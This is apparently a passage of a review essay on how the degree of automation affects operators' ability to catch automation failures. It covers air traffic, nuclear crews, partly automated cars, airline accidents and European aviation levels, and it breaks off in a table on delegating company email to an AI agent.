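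In the second life-support experiment, experiencing an early failure cut the share of students who followed the final wrong diagnosis from 20 to 5 per cent. With 44 students in each group, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 29 percentage points.

The main drawback was the extra checking, and the experiment gives no figure for how much this changed workload. The aid in that experiment also waited for an answer, which reminded the student to check. Operators of a machine that acts unprompted would have to remember to check, so the training may not help them as much.

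In *Reducing the Costs of Automation Failure by Providing Voluntary Automation Checking Tools*, Bowden, Long and Loft (2024) studied automation that acted unprompted. In their air traffic simulation, some participants could use a tool that reliably indicated whether two aircraft were in conflict. When the automation failed, participants with the tool intervened faster than those without it, but more slowly than participants who had the tool and detected every conflict by hand.

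The tool removed only part of the delay. Bowden and her colleagues suggested that participants lost time deciding whether to believe the tool or the automation, which had made no mistakes until then. If so, even a better tool would leave some delay, because the operator would still have to overrule automation that had always been right. A voluntary tool adds work only when an operator chooses to use it, but it can't help an operator who doesn't suspect a failure.

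### Displays that explain the machine's choice

Wickens hoped that clearer displays would make failures less harmful without reducing the benefits of automation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested one such display with 131 students in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). For each mission, a program compared two uncrewed vehicles on travel time, fuel consumption and risk of discovery, allowing for conditions such as rain, and proposed one of them. The student had 25 seconds to accept the proposal or choose the other vehicle.

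Each student completed 100 missions with a basic display, which showed how much weight the program gave to each factor, and another 100 with a fuller display, which also showed the program's calculations as bar graphs. The program was wrong on a quarter of the missions because it left out a condition or miscalculated its effect. A careful student could find the error on the fuller display, where it appeared as a missing symbol or a wrong number.

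| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

At these rates, students would make about 82.5 correct decisions in 100 missions with the basic display and 86.5 with the fuller one. Almost all of the improvement came from accepting good advice. Students had chosen correctly in 82 to 84 per cent of practice missions without the program, so the program seems to have given them little or no advantage with the basic display.

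Decisions became faster and the work slightly easier, which is part of the free lunch that Wickens hoped for. The part that concerns failures did not appear. Students with the fuller display became more inclined to agree with the program, and some may have felt reassured by the presence of an explanation without checking whether it was right.

About half of the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90 or 60 per cent sure. These labels were accurate. When the program was wrong, these students rejected 74 per cent of the "somewhat" confident proposals and 64 per cent of the "highly" confident ones. But they also rejected more good proposals when the program was only "somewhat" confident, and on average they did no better than students without the labels.

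Other studies have given mixed results. A systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes experiments in which people with more transparent systems rejected more wrong proposals, and others in which they responded sooner to hazards. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also reports that transparency usually improves people's use of advice, but cites studies that found no benefit and one in which transparency made people agree with the advice too readily.

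Operators' beliefs about the machine's reliability may explain some of this variation. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gegoff and colleagues told participants in advance how reliable the advice would be. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they expected low reliability, but not when they expected high reliability. This is discouraging because operators are least prepared for a failure when the machine is usually right.

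None of these results settles Wickens's prediction that a clearer display helps operators recover from the *first* failure of a highly automated system. The program in the vehicle experiment was wrong 25 times in every 100 missions, and students learned after each mission whether it had been right. They also had to give the program an answer every time. When a machine acts by itself, even a display that fully explains what it is doing can fail to help if the operator is looking elsewhere.

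### Handing work back to the operator

Adaptive automation adjusts how much the machine does as the operator's condition changes. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) tested it with 14 professional air traffic controllers from Italy. Each supervised about 100 aircraft in a 45-minute simulation based on traffic at Munich airport.

The automation resolved conflicts and other problems itself at the high setting, but only highlighted them for the controller to act on at the low setting. The low setting also enlarged the sector and put questions about the traffic on the screen. A program calculated a vigilance score from the controller's brain activity, which was recorded by electrodes on the scalp. Every five minutes, the system switched to the low setting if the controller's vigilance had mostly been low, and to the high setting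 if not.

The average vigilance score rose from 0.42 in a scenario fixed at the high setting to 0.51, and the share of time in low vigilance fell from 60 to 39 per cent. Controllers also looked at newly arrived aircraft slightly sooner. Their workload ratings rose from 38 to 43, but the difference was not statistically significant. The automation left controllers so little to do at the high setting that the researchers could not measure their performance, so it is unknown how many more failures they would have caught.

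The improvement in vigilance is also hard to interpret, because Di Flumeri and colleagues used the same score to trigger the change and to measure its success. They calibrated the score on a quiet 15-minute session, treating the first five minutes, when they asked the controller two questions, as high vigilance and the last five as low. The score might therefore rise because a controller has more to do, even if she is no more likely to notice a failure. The faster looks at new aircraft are better evidence, since they don't depend on the score.

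The researchers did not test a system that changed settings at random, though they acknowledged that doing so would have shown whether the timing of the changes mattered. Four of the ten authors worked for the company BrainSigns and had patented a method for estimating mental states, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

The air traffic results of Griffiths and colleagues complicate the decision about when to hand work back to the operator. A controller whose attention is drifting in a quiet sector may benefit from having more to do. But the students in their experiment missed more conflicts when they felt busier or more tired than usual, and more work could make an operator in that state perform worse. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that a system could automate more when demands increase and less when the operator is at risk of missing a failure. In their data, however,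 rising workload was a sign of that risk, so under these two rules the system would have to increase and reduce automation at the same time. They also mention rescheduling tasks, which could relieve a busy controller without automating more of the decisions.

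## Simulator studies with professional operators

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from students who learned a simulated task within hours. Trained crews may respond to automation differently, and Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the meta-analysis on this ground. Only four of its 18 experiments had participants other than students, and in their view those four showed little of the trade-off.

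Some of these participants were doing unfamiliar work. Calhoun and colleagues (2009) had military personnel plan routes for uncrewed aircraft, a task outside their expertise. Cummings and Mitchell (2007) recruited military personnel whose expertise only partly matched a futuristic task. By contrast, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested air traffic controllers, and Sarter and Schroeder tested commercial pilots in their icing experiment.

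The table gives the values of Kendall's tau, the rank correlation between the degree of automation (DOA) and each outcome.

| Experiment | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues | −0.816 | no value | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | no value | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder | +1 | no value | no value |

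Routine performance improved with DOA only among the pilots, so even the benefit of automation, the best-supported pooled result, looks doubtful in these experiments. The table contains much less evidence about the harm, because only one of the four experiments has a value for return-to-manual performance. The icing experiment also supports the lumberjack effect more than its row shows, because the table has no column for harm from wrong commands.

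Wickens and colleagues complained that the critics had attached caveats to studies that supported the effect but not to those that contradicted it. The complaint has some force, because tau values of zero summarize the following results poorly. Calhoun and colleagues had six participants, and Cummings and Mitchell had three in each condition. Experiments that small will often produce a tau of zero whether or not there is a real effect. Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 controllers, who by a later critic's account performed better with the aid than without it in normal conditions (p = 0.01). When the aid was unreliable, they tended to do worse than by hand, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.14).

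### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

The critics then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). It tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. The article appeared online in 2019, but the data apparently came from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway.

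Eight crews of three used a computerised procedure system, software that guides operators through the steps of a procedure. One condition was manual, and the system did successively more of the work in the other three. Each crew worked in all four conditions, with a different version of the scenario each time.

A scenario began with a half-hour test of the plant's pressure relief system. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the connected relief valves closed properly. One relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue, because its next step required conditions that the plant no longer met. The crew could solve the problem by closing a separate block valve, though this was far from obvious. A disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall, and an automatic reactor shutdown then each brought the relief system into use again. Each time, the crew had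 to close the block valve quickly to limit the loss of coolant.

The researchers found that DOA had no reliable effect on how well or how quickly crews dealt with the failure, and that workload did not fall as DOA rose. Situation awareness rose with DOA, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

The rise in awareness may be less impressive than the reported effect size implies. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) gave an effect size of 0.30, which suggests that DOA explained 30 per cent of the variation in awareness after allowing for differences between operators. That figure comes from a test for a steady upward trend. The test for any difference among the four conditions gave F(3, 63) = 2.68, which corresponds to (3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63), or about 11 per cent. The trend test is more relevant, though, because the lumberjack effect predicts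 a direction.

The number 63 also implies that the analysis covered about 22 individuals, since (22 − 1) × 3 = 63. But the operators worked in eight crews, and the members of a crew saw the same events and talked to one another. If the analysis treated them as independent, it overstates how certain the result is.

Jamieson and Skraaning described an earlier experiment on procedure automation at the French utility EDF whose results also went against the predicted trade-off. More automation made routine work more efficient and had no detected effect on the handling of failures, workload or situation awareness. However, the participants were mostly engineers, worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. The reported statistic, F(2, 10), would fit six people who each worked in three conditions. An experiment that small could easily miss a decline in how well people handled failures.

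In a Halden study from 2009, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers identified 17 cases in which operators had probably lost touch with the process and 127 in which they were still in touch. After further analysis, they concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. But the automation was always at a high level, so the study cannot show whether operators would have done better with less automation.

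### Whether the right thing failed

Wickens and colleagues argued in 2020 that the experiment with the stuck valve was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. One of their five objections was that a valve had failed, whereas the effect concerns failures of the automation. In a proper test, the procedure system would have become unavailable or suggested a wrong step. If the system works properly and helps crews deal with faults, a more automated version might well help them more.

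This objection is partly right. The experiment did not test whether crews would follow wrong advice, which is where some of the clearest harm appeared among pilots. But the stuck valve halted the automated procedure, so the crew had to take over. That is close to the unplanned conditions that Wickens counted as automation failures in 2021, and a plant operator would care little which component had caused the trouble.

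Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2018), in *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System*, made the procedure system itself fail in a pilot study at a training simulator. In one case the system's automatic evaluation of steps failed, in another it no longer kept the operator's place in the procedure, and in a third it stopped working altogether. They wanted to explore how operators responded and find questions for later research, so the study does not settle how DOA affects recovery, but it shows that the test Wickens and colleagues asked for can be done.

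### What the crews knew and how they felt

The disagreement about situation awareness is harder to resolve. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight measurements of the plant's state had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' judgements. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also thought the ratings partly reflected general knowledge of the plant.

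General knowledge of reactors cannot easily explain the rise, because the same crews worked in every condition and presumably knew as much in each. A more automated procedure might have drawn their attention to the measurements that mattered, which would be a benefit. But operators need the current values to respond to a failure, and the questionnaire did not test whether they knew them.

Crews also gave their ratings at the end of the scenario, so a crew that took ten minutes to understand the problem could still give excellent ratings. The researchers later replied that operators had to keep their understanding up to date because the stuck valve kept causing trouble. That makes the ratings more credible as a measure of what crews had learned, but it does not show what they knew when the valve first stuck.

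In their response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), the critics pointed out that the meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures of situation awareness. The charge of inconsistency is fair, because the meta-analysis had counted errors of omission and commission as evidence of lost awareness. It also weakens the case on both sides, since neither the pooled result nor the rise among the nuclear crews is based entirely on tests of what operators knew at the time.

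The crews' ratings fitted the lumberjack effect better than their performance did. At higher DOA they reported worse cooperation with the automation and more difficulty from being out of the loop, or out of touch with what the automation was doing. Both effects were clear (0.41 and 0.20 on the same measure of explained variation). Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight because the questions addressed the trade-off directly.

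The critics answered that the operators might have disliked the automation because it was unfamiliar. That is possible, and a crew can feel out of touch and still perform well. But experienced operators may also notice a danger before it affects performance in the few events of an experiment. If the operators had kept up their performance by working harder, their workload ratings might have risen, but the researchers found no such change. The operators' opinions are therefore a good reason to look for a problem, though they do not establish that crews would recover worse.

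### How much eight crews can show

Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough to detect a difference in performance. Comparing each crew's response in the manual condition with its response at the highest DOA would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average change were about 1.2 standard deviations of the crews' changes. For a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, the size of the delay with the acting aid in the air traffic experiment of Griffiths and colleagues, the chance would be about 20 per cent. A test for a trend across all four conditions could be somewhat more sensitive, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss in performance.

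The critics conceded that statistical power may have been somewhat low and added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. In this larger analysis, DOA again had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put its power at 0.94, a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This is their best answer to any of the five objections, but if they assumed a large effect, the analysis could still have missed a moderate one.

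Another weakness is that all four versions of the scenario included a stuck relief valve, so after the first one a crew had reason to expect another. More data of the same kind would not fix this. Wickens has argued that the harm is greatest at the first failure, and with eight crews divided among four conditions, only about two crews would have met their first stuck valve in any one condition. The researchers replied that the problem stayed difficult, because some crews never found the solution and others did not apply it consistently. But that difficulty does not show that the later failures still surprised the crews.

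Finally, the researchers did not measure routine performance, although their 2018 table has a zero for it. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the study could not fully test a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure. Researchers can in principle test the predicted harm without testing the benefit, but a routine measure would have shown whether the more automated procedures made any difference to normal work. If they made none, perhaps because the crews did much of the work themselves anyway, there would be little reason to expect a difference when something failed.

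The five objections show that the experiment did not refute the lumberjack effect, but they are not evidence for it. Wickens and colleagues accepted this when they called the effect's applicability to complex real work an open question. *The Harder They Fall* maintains the critics' sceptical conclusion and cautions designers that evidence from complex work is lacking. The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about what designers should assume in the meantime.

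### What counts as an automation failure

The argument about the valve led the critics to examine what counts as an automation failure. Their article *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that some definitions are too narrow because they include only faults in the aid, which leaves out cases where working automation receives false data. It finds other definitions too broad because they include every misunderstanding, so researchers can't tell which kind of failure an experiment has tested.

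The article proposes a taxonomy with three kinds of problem that automation creates for operators. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of problem | What goes wrong | Example with an infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | A single automatic function stops or malfunctions | The pump loses power and stops delivering the drug |
| Systemic failure | Automation acts on bad data, hides a fault elsewhere, works against another system or operates outside the conditions it was designed for | A faulty sensor reports low blood pressure, and the pump raises the dose |
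| Interaction breakdown | The design misleads the operator or hides what the automation is doing | The pump changes to another mode without displaying the change |

The taxonomy lists human and organisational slips separately. These slips include switching automation off by accident and relying on operators with too little training.

The nurse's task differs in the three examples. When the pump loses power, she has to notice that it has stopped and give the drug another way. When the sensor is faulty, the pump appears to work perfectly, and she has to doubt a reading that the pump has already acted on. Being able to set a dose by hand would help her in the first case but not much in the second. An experiment in which an aid stops giving output may therefore be weak evidence of how people recover from a failure that looks like normal operation.

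The boundaries between the categories are less clear than the examples suggest. If a diagnostic aid gives a wrong answer because of a programming error, that is an elementary failure, but it also misleads the physician, which looks like an interaction breakdown. The critics replied that they had sorted failures by how they arise, while this objection sorts them by their effect on the operator. Sorting failures by how they arise is a reasonable way to build a taxonomy, but a researcher who wants to predict recovery needs to know the effect. Another critic pointed out that nobody had shown that people respond differently to each category.

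The Halden researchers have begun a simulator programme on systemic failures, such as automation hiding a fault in the plant or two automatic systems working against each other (Skraaning, 2024). Operators work individually in a compact simulator of a small modular reactor. The researchers aim to learn how such failures affect performance and safety, and then to test ways of helping operators cope. Testing operators one at a time makes data easier to collect, but it leaves out the colleagues who might catch a mistake in a real control room.

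### Evidence for an absence

From a p-value above 0.05 alone, researchers cannot tell whether there is no effect or the experiment was too small to detect one. A commentary published with the taxonomy in 2024 proposed using Bayesian statistics to address this problem, both in new studies and in reanalyses of the existing experiments with experts. The main tool is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. On the commentary's scale, a factor above 3 is weak evidence, above 10 strong and above 100 very strong.

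An invented example shows what this would add. Suppose the lumberjack effect predicts a loss of 0.46 standard deviations at the highest DOA, and eight crews show on average no loss at all. If the crews' changes are normally distributed with a known spread, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is:

exp(8 × 0.46² / 2) ≈ 2.3

That is not even weak evidence, although the result looked about as bad for the lumberjack effect as it could. With 32 crews and the same average, the factor would be about 30. If the predicted loss had been 1.2 standard deviations, eight crews would have been enough for a factor of about 300. A small experiment can therefore provide strong evidence against a very large loss but almost none against a moderate one.

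The critics were wary of the proposal because Bayesian results can depend on subjective initial beliefs. In the example, somebody has to choose the 0.46, which can't be derived from the pooled ranks because they contain no effect sizes. I think this would be less of a drawback than they feared, since a theory that doesn't specify the size of the expected loss is hard to test with any statistics.

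### A test both sides could accept

Other nuclear studies address parts of the question. In *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared how three levels of automation in emergency procedures affect operators' workload and situation awareness. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared two levels of automation in a simulated emergency procedure, with every participant working at both. They studied workload, an early step in the lumberjack argument, but not recovery from a failure.

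A better test would use licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, as the critics want, and would measure routine performance before anything failed, as Wickens and colleagues want. Crews would practise with the procedure system until it was familiar, so that dislike of a new tool could not explain poor ratings. Some crews would then face a stuck valve that the automation could not handle, and others would face a procedure system that wrongly marked a step as complete. Each kind of failure would occur at both a low and a high DOA.

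To measure situation awareness, the researchers could pause some runs just before the failure and ask the crew for current values, such as whether a particular valve was open. They would leave other runs uninterrupted, in case the questions made crews more alert. Ratings of importance at the end would show whether the two measures agree.

The main comparison would use only each crew's first failure, because a crew can be surprised only once. The researchers would therefore have to compare different crews at low and high DOA. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, they would need about 75 crews at each DOA for each of the two kinds of failure. That makes 300 crews, or 900 operators if each crew has three. For a difference of one standard deviation, they would need 17 crews in each group, or 68 in all.

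Several plants could share the work by including the test in their crews' simulator training. The two sides would also have to agree beforehand on the smallest loss in performance that matters. Engineers could base it on the plant, such as how many seconds a crew can leave a relief valve open before the loss of coolant becomes dangerous. With that figure fixed, a Bayes factor could measure the evidence for or against a harmful delay, and neither side could reinterpret a disappointing result afterwards. If crews at high DOA handled the stuck valve as well as the others but accepted more false reports from the procedure system, designers would know which failures to prepare crews for.

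## Experience in aircraft and cars

Airlines and car makers have already given automation to large numbers of people who do real work and can be badly hurt if they fail to step in, whereas bringing hundreds of nuclear crews together for one experiment would be difficult. Nobody randomly assigns these operators to a degree of automation (DOA), so the effects of the automation are harder to separate from those of the person, the road or the flight.

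### What a partly automated car does

A car with partial driving automation steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. This is level 2 on the standard scale, which runs from 0 (manual driving) to 5 (full automation).

To stay in its lane and keep its distance, the car has to detect the lane markings and the vehicle ahead, work out how fast it is closing on that vehicle, choose a correction, and adjust the steering, throttle or brakes. The car's stage profile for this narrow task is (2, 2, 2, 2), or high at every stage. For the rest of driving, such as noticing a child who is about to run into the road, the profile may be close to (0, 0, 0, 0).

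The stage profile leaves out the driver's duty to keep watching. An infusion system that monitors blood pressure spares the nurse some of that work, but a level 2 driver has to watch the road as if the car had no sensors. At level 3 the driver does not have to supervise while the system is operating, even if the car does the same work at every stage as a level 2 car. The driving levels partly grade the driver's responsibility, so they are a poor substitute for DOA. They also omit some automation. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that the 2016 version of the driving standard excludes automated emergency braking and lane keeping assistance, although both intervene in how the car moves.

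An older review suggests that automating the steering makes a large difference. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, compared manual driving with adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed and distance, and with systems that also steer. On average, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 out of 100 for manual driving, 38.6 with cruise control and 22.7 when the car also steered. Compared with manual driving, drivers completed 12 per cent more tasks on an in-car display with cruise control, and 161 per cent more when the car also steered.

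The likely reason is that a driver who steers has to look at the road and make a correction at least every three seconds, which leaves little time for anything else. If so, attention to the road may drop suddenly at one step in the degree of autonomy. But the workload figures are unweighted averages from 32 studies, some of which tested only two of the three arrangements, so part of the jump could come from differences between the studies.

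### Where drivers look

Vasta and Biondi pooled 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, that compared level 2 (partial) automation with manual driving. The studies had 1,482 participants in total. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, and a positive number means more of the outcome with the automation on. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

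| Outcome | Independent samples | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road | 17 | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Other activities, all studies | 10 | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Other activities, simulators | 3 | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Other activities, real roads | 7 | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Drivers looked away more without finding the work easier. This doesn't fit well with the lumberjack argument, which starts from the idea that automation lowers workload. However, when drivers had the same extra task in both modes, they rated their workload 0.58 standard deviations lower with the automation on. Without an extra task there was no clear difference. Perhaps automation frees some attention, but drivers notice this only when they have another task. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers find other things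 to do because supervising the car bores them, which could bring their workload back up.

Reaction times gave a slightly different result. Drivers responded a little more slowly to test signals with the automation on (0.13 standard deviations), which researchers usually interpret as higher workload. But bored drivers can also be slow, so the slower responses could mean either too much work or too little.

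The result for glances is the best supported of the three. Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias for workload and other activities, but not for glances, and the effect on glances did not differ reliably between simulators and roads. Some of the extra glances may have been part of the driver's job, because the largest increase was in looking at the instrument panel, where drivers might check what the automation is doing. Checking the panel cannot explain the whole increase, because glances at other places off the road also increased, by 0.40 standard deviations.

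The effect on other activities is much less certain, as it was large in the simulators and close to zero on real roads. Drivers may be more careful when the danger is real. But most of the road studies restricted phones or had researchers monitoring the drivers, which would discourage activities such as texting. The road results may therefore understate the effect on drivers who are alone.

### Driving with automation for weeks

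Drivers may also need time to become comfortable enough to look away. Reagan and colleagues (2021) recorded ten drivers for four weeks. According to Vasta and Biondi, the drivers engaged in other activities no more or less overall with the automation on than when driving manually. However, they handled their phones more with the automation on, but only in the second part of the driving.

The lumberjack argument predicts this. A driver who has seen the car keep its lane for weeks has less reason to expect trouble. Getting used to the cameras is a less likely explanation, since it should have affected manual driving too. In two other studies, only people who had used such systems before did more non-driving activities when the automation was on. Those drivers may have differed from the others in other ways, for instance because people who like gadgets are more likely to buy automated cars.

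Even year-long recordings of drivers have given conflicting results. Dunn and colleagues (2021) found that a group of 30 drivers looked away from the road more and did more non-driving tasks with their eyes or hands when the automation was on, but a group of 120 showed no such difference. Noble and colleagues (2021) followed 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation on, these drivers looked away more often and for longer in total, and their longest single glance was longer, but their average glance was not.

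The driver's longest glance away from the road probably matters most for safety. US guidelines for in-car displays treat a single glance of more than two seconds as distracting. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 61 metres in that time. Many short glances could keep a driver's average low, but during one long glance the driver could still miss the moment when they needed to intervene.

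Drivers outside an experiment also choose when to switch the automation on. Cooper and colleagues (2023) recorded 30 drivers over six to eight weeks. The drivers engaged less in activities other than driving when they could choose whether to use the automation than when the researchers told them to drive with it or without it. Results from studies that assign the mode may therefore not apply to ordinary use.

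Crash statistics are also hard to interpret because drivers choose where to use automation. Suppose manual driving leads to 1 crash per million kilometres on motorways and 4 in towns, and drivers do half of their manual driving in each. Their overall manual rate is 2.5. If they use automation only on motorways and have 1.2 crashes per million kilometres with it, automation looks more than twice as safe as manual driving, although it has raised the motorway crash rate by 20 per cent.

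Road studies also provide much less evidence about intervention than about monitoring. If a car needed an urgent correction once every 10,000 kilometres, ten people driving 1,500 kilometres each would meet an average of 1.5 such events in total, with a 22 per cent chance of meeting none. Researchers can make the aid fail on purpose in icing experiments and simulated air traffic control, but doing so on a public road would be reckless.

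### A climb to 41,000 feet

Aviation investigators study cases where intervention fails, such as the crash of Pinnacle Airlines Flight 3701 at Jefferson City, Missouri, in October 2004. The US National Transportation Safety Board called the crew's use of the autopilot's vertical speed mode "a misuse of automation". It had let the aircraft reach 41,000 feet in a "critically low energy state", which roughly means it was flying slowly, with little spare thrust to regain speed.

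In vertical speed mode, the autopilot holds the rate of climb that the pilot selects. Engines produce less thrust at high altitude, and if they cannot sustain that rate, the autopilot raises the nose and the aircraft loses speed as it climbs. Suppose an aircraft flying at 220 metres per second (about 430 knots) can sustain a climb of 300 feet per minute, but the pilot has selected 500. The missing 200 feet per minute is about 1 metre per second, and the speed lost each second is:

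9.8 × 1 / 220 ≈ 0.045 metres per second

That is about 5 knots every minute. A pilot could easily overlook such a slow change, because the aircraft keeps climbing exactly as instructed.

The autopilot had taken over the action implementation stage, while the crew still chose the mode, which is part of decision and action selection. The Board found the error in that choice and did not blame a faulty autopilot. Keeping the decision with the crew did not protect them, since they apparently did not foresee how the autopilot would carry it out. Automating the implementation probably also made the mistake less noticeable, because pilots flying by hand would have had to keep raising the nose themselves.

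The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a team of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers, cites the accident as an example of pilots not knowing enough about the consequences of a mode. The group also had observers' records of normal flights, in which crews who called out and checked their modes correctly still sometimes became confused. Those who avoided confusion did so by anticipating what each mode would do.

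### Accidents and the flights that ended well

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reviewed many accident reports to see how common particular problems were. Pilots were out of the control loop in more than half of the accidents, made errors in selecting a mode in 27 per cent, and were overconfident in the automation in about a quarter.

These figures fit the lumberjack effect, but they do not measure how much being out of the loop adds to the risk of an accident. If pilots were out of the loop in half of accidents and also in half of uneventful flights, being out of the loop would add no risk. If the share for uneventful flights were only a tenth, the odds of an accident would be nine times as high when pilots were out of the loop. Investigators also know how the flight ended when they judge the crew's state of mind, which may make them more likely to see a lapse.

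Accident reports alone can give a misleading picture of equipment malfunctions. Observers recorded malfunctions on 20 per cent of normal flights, while investigators named them as a factor in only 15 per cent of accidents. The observers probably counted small faults that an investigator would ignore, and crews usually coped with them. Malfunctions were also involved in more than half of the major incidents, which the group regarded as cases where pilots had dealt with the danger successfully. The group noted that very few sources of safety data record such successes.

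Records of normal flights also help explain complacency. Crews commonly skipped some of the required checks on what they had entered into the flight computer, usually without consequence. The stored routes were nearly always right, so a careful check took time and seldom found an error. After hundreds of safe flights, a pilot can come to believe that the check is unnecessary and skip it on a flight when it is needed.

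There was less evidence about the loss of manual skill. Almost every group interviewed for the report mentioned a possible decline, but few had direct evidence, because airlines usually did not collect data on manual flying skills. Unlike laboratories, airlines have pilots who use automation for years, so regular tests of manual flying would be valuable for research as well as training.

### Why several airlines dropped fixed levels

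The 2013 report, overseen by Kathy Abbott and two other co-chairs, also describes how airlines turned levels of automation into rules for pilots. Several began with a rigid hierarchy of levels, but after using it in training and on flights, they concluded that the hierarchy did not exist, because pilots can switch on parts of the system separately and in different combinations.

The report names four such parts: the autopilot, the flight director (which displays guidance for the pilot to follow), automatic thrust control, and the flight management system, which handles the planned route. If each could only be on or off, there would be 16 combinations and 120 pairs of combinations. Only 65 of those pairs have one combination that includes everything in the other and more. For example, pilots using the autopilot without automatic thrust have neither more nor less automation, in this sense,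 than pilots using automatic thrust without the autopilot.

The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination of automated systems that suited the situation. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group also doubted that confused pilots should be told to switch everything off. In some aircraft it might be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust on, because removing all the automation at once gives the crew more to do just when they are struggling.

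Jamieson and Skraaning cite this experience as evidence against levels of automation in general. It is strong evidence against using a single scale of levels to instruct pilots, but weaker evidence against DOA, which leaves some pairs of systems unranked and is meant to predict performance, not to instruct pilots. The same report also supports the concern behind the lumberjack effect, since it found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automation and hesitate to intervene.

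### Levels in European aviation

European authorities still use levels, but to approve and plan systems. In the proposed third issue of its Concept Paper on artificial intelligence, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) keeps two levels from the previous issue and explores a third. Level 1 is "human augmentation/assistance" and level 2 is "human-AI cooperation and collaboration". The names describe how person and machine relate, although the levels broadly follow the order of the four stages.

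*EASA AI concept paper*, an unofficial essay, explains that EASA's level 1A systems help people perceive a situation, while level 1B systems help them choose a decision or action. AIN's *EASA addresses AI implementation updated concept paper* (2024) places Daedalean's camera-based landing aid at level 1A. At level 2, EASA allows "automatic decision-making under the oversight of a human end user" and says that such systems need new human factors guidance. The boundary between levels 1 and 2 is therefore roughly where Wickens and his colleagues expected operators to become more vulnerable.

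Pilot oversight could mean either approving each of a system's decisions or only being able to interrupt them. A regulator would need to know which applies, and how much time the pilot has to respond, before relying on the pilot as a safeguard.

The *European ATM Master Plan* (2025) comes from SESAR JU, the EU's air traffic research partnership. Its appendix, *Automation roadmap*, grades "levels of human roles" instead. At level 1 the controller is an "enhanced decision-maker" who makes every decision after seeing an overview of all the feasible options. In terms of the four stages, that would mean a lot of automation in gathering and analysing information, a little in choosing and possibly none in acting.

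The roadmap uses the terms of the stages to describe its long-term aim, which includes "full decision-making and action implementation" by the automation. Under the roadmap, controllers would also cover wider areas and qualify by their ability to operate the system rather than by their knowledge of particular sectors. That would make it easier to move staff to where they are needed. But controllers who know the system better than the local traffic may have more trouble taking over when the system fails, so the new licensing exams would need to test manual recovery in unfamiliar airspace.

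## AI agents that search, decide and act

Aircraft and car automation does jobs that engineers defined in advance. An AI agent built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, is more flexible. It can use tools such as a search function, a web browser or an email account, so its autonomy at each stage depends on what people delegate to it. One company may use it for a single stage of a task and another for all four.

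Researchers were dividing agents' work into stages long before language models. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) describes a scheme that Lewis published in 1998. One type of agent in the scheme, the filter agent, takes over perceiving, interpreting and evaluating information. The standard example is an email filter that picks out important messages, which newer agents can also answer.

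### Four ways to handle a company's email

Suppose a company gets 200 emails a day and one employee, the operator, is responsible for answering them. The table describes four ways she could use an agent. Each profile lists the scores for the four stages in order, on the same scale from 0 (she does the work) to 2 (a high level of automation).

| What the agent does | Stage profile | What the operator sees | What she can stop |
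|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks messages | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Every message, in the agent's order | Every reply, since she writes them all |
| Summarises messages | (2, 2, 0, 0) | The summaries, and the originals if she opens them | Every reply, since she writes them all |
| Proposes replies and sends those she approves | (2, 2, 2, 1) | The draft replies, and the originals if she opens them | Any reply before it goes out |
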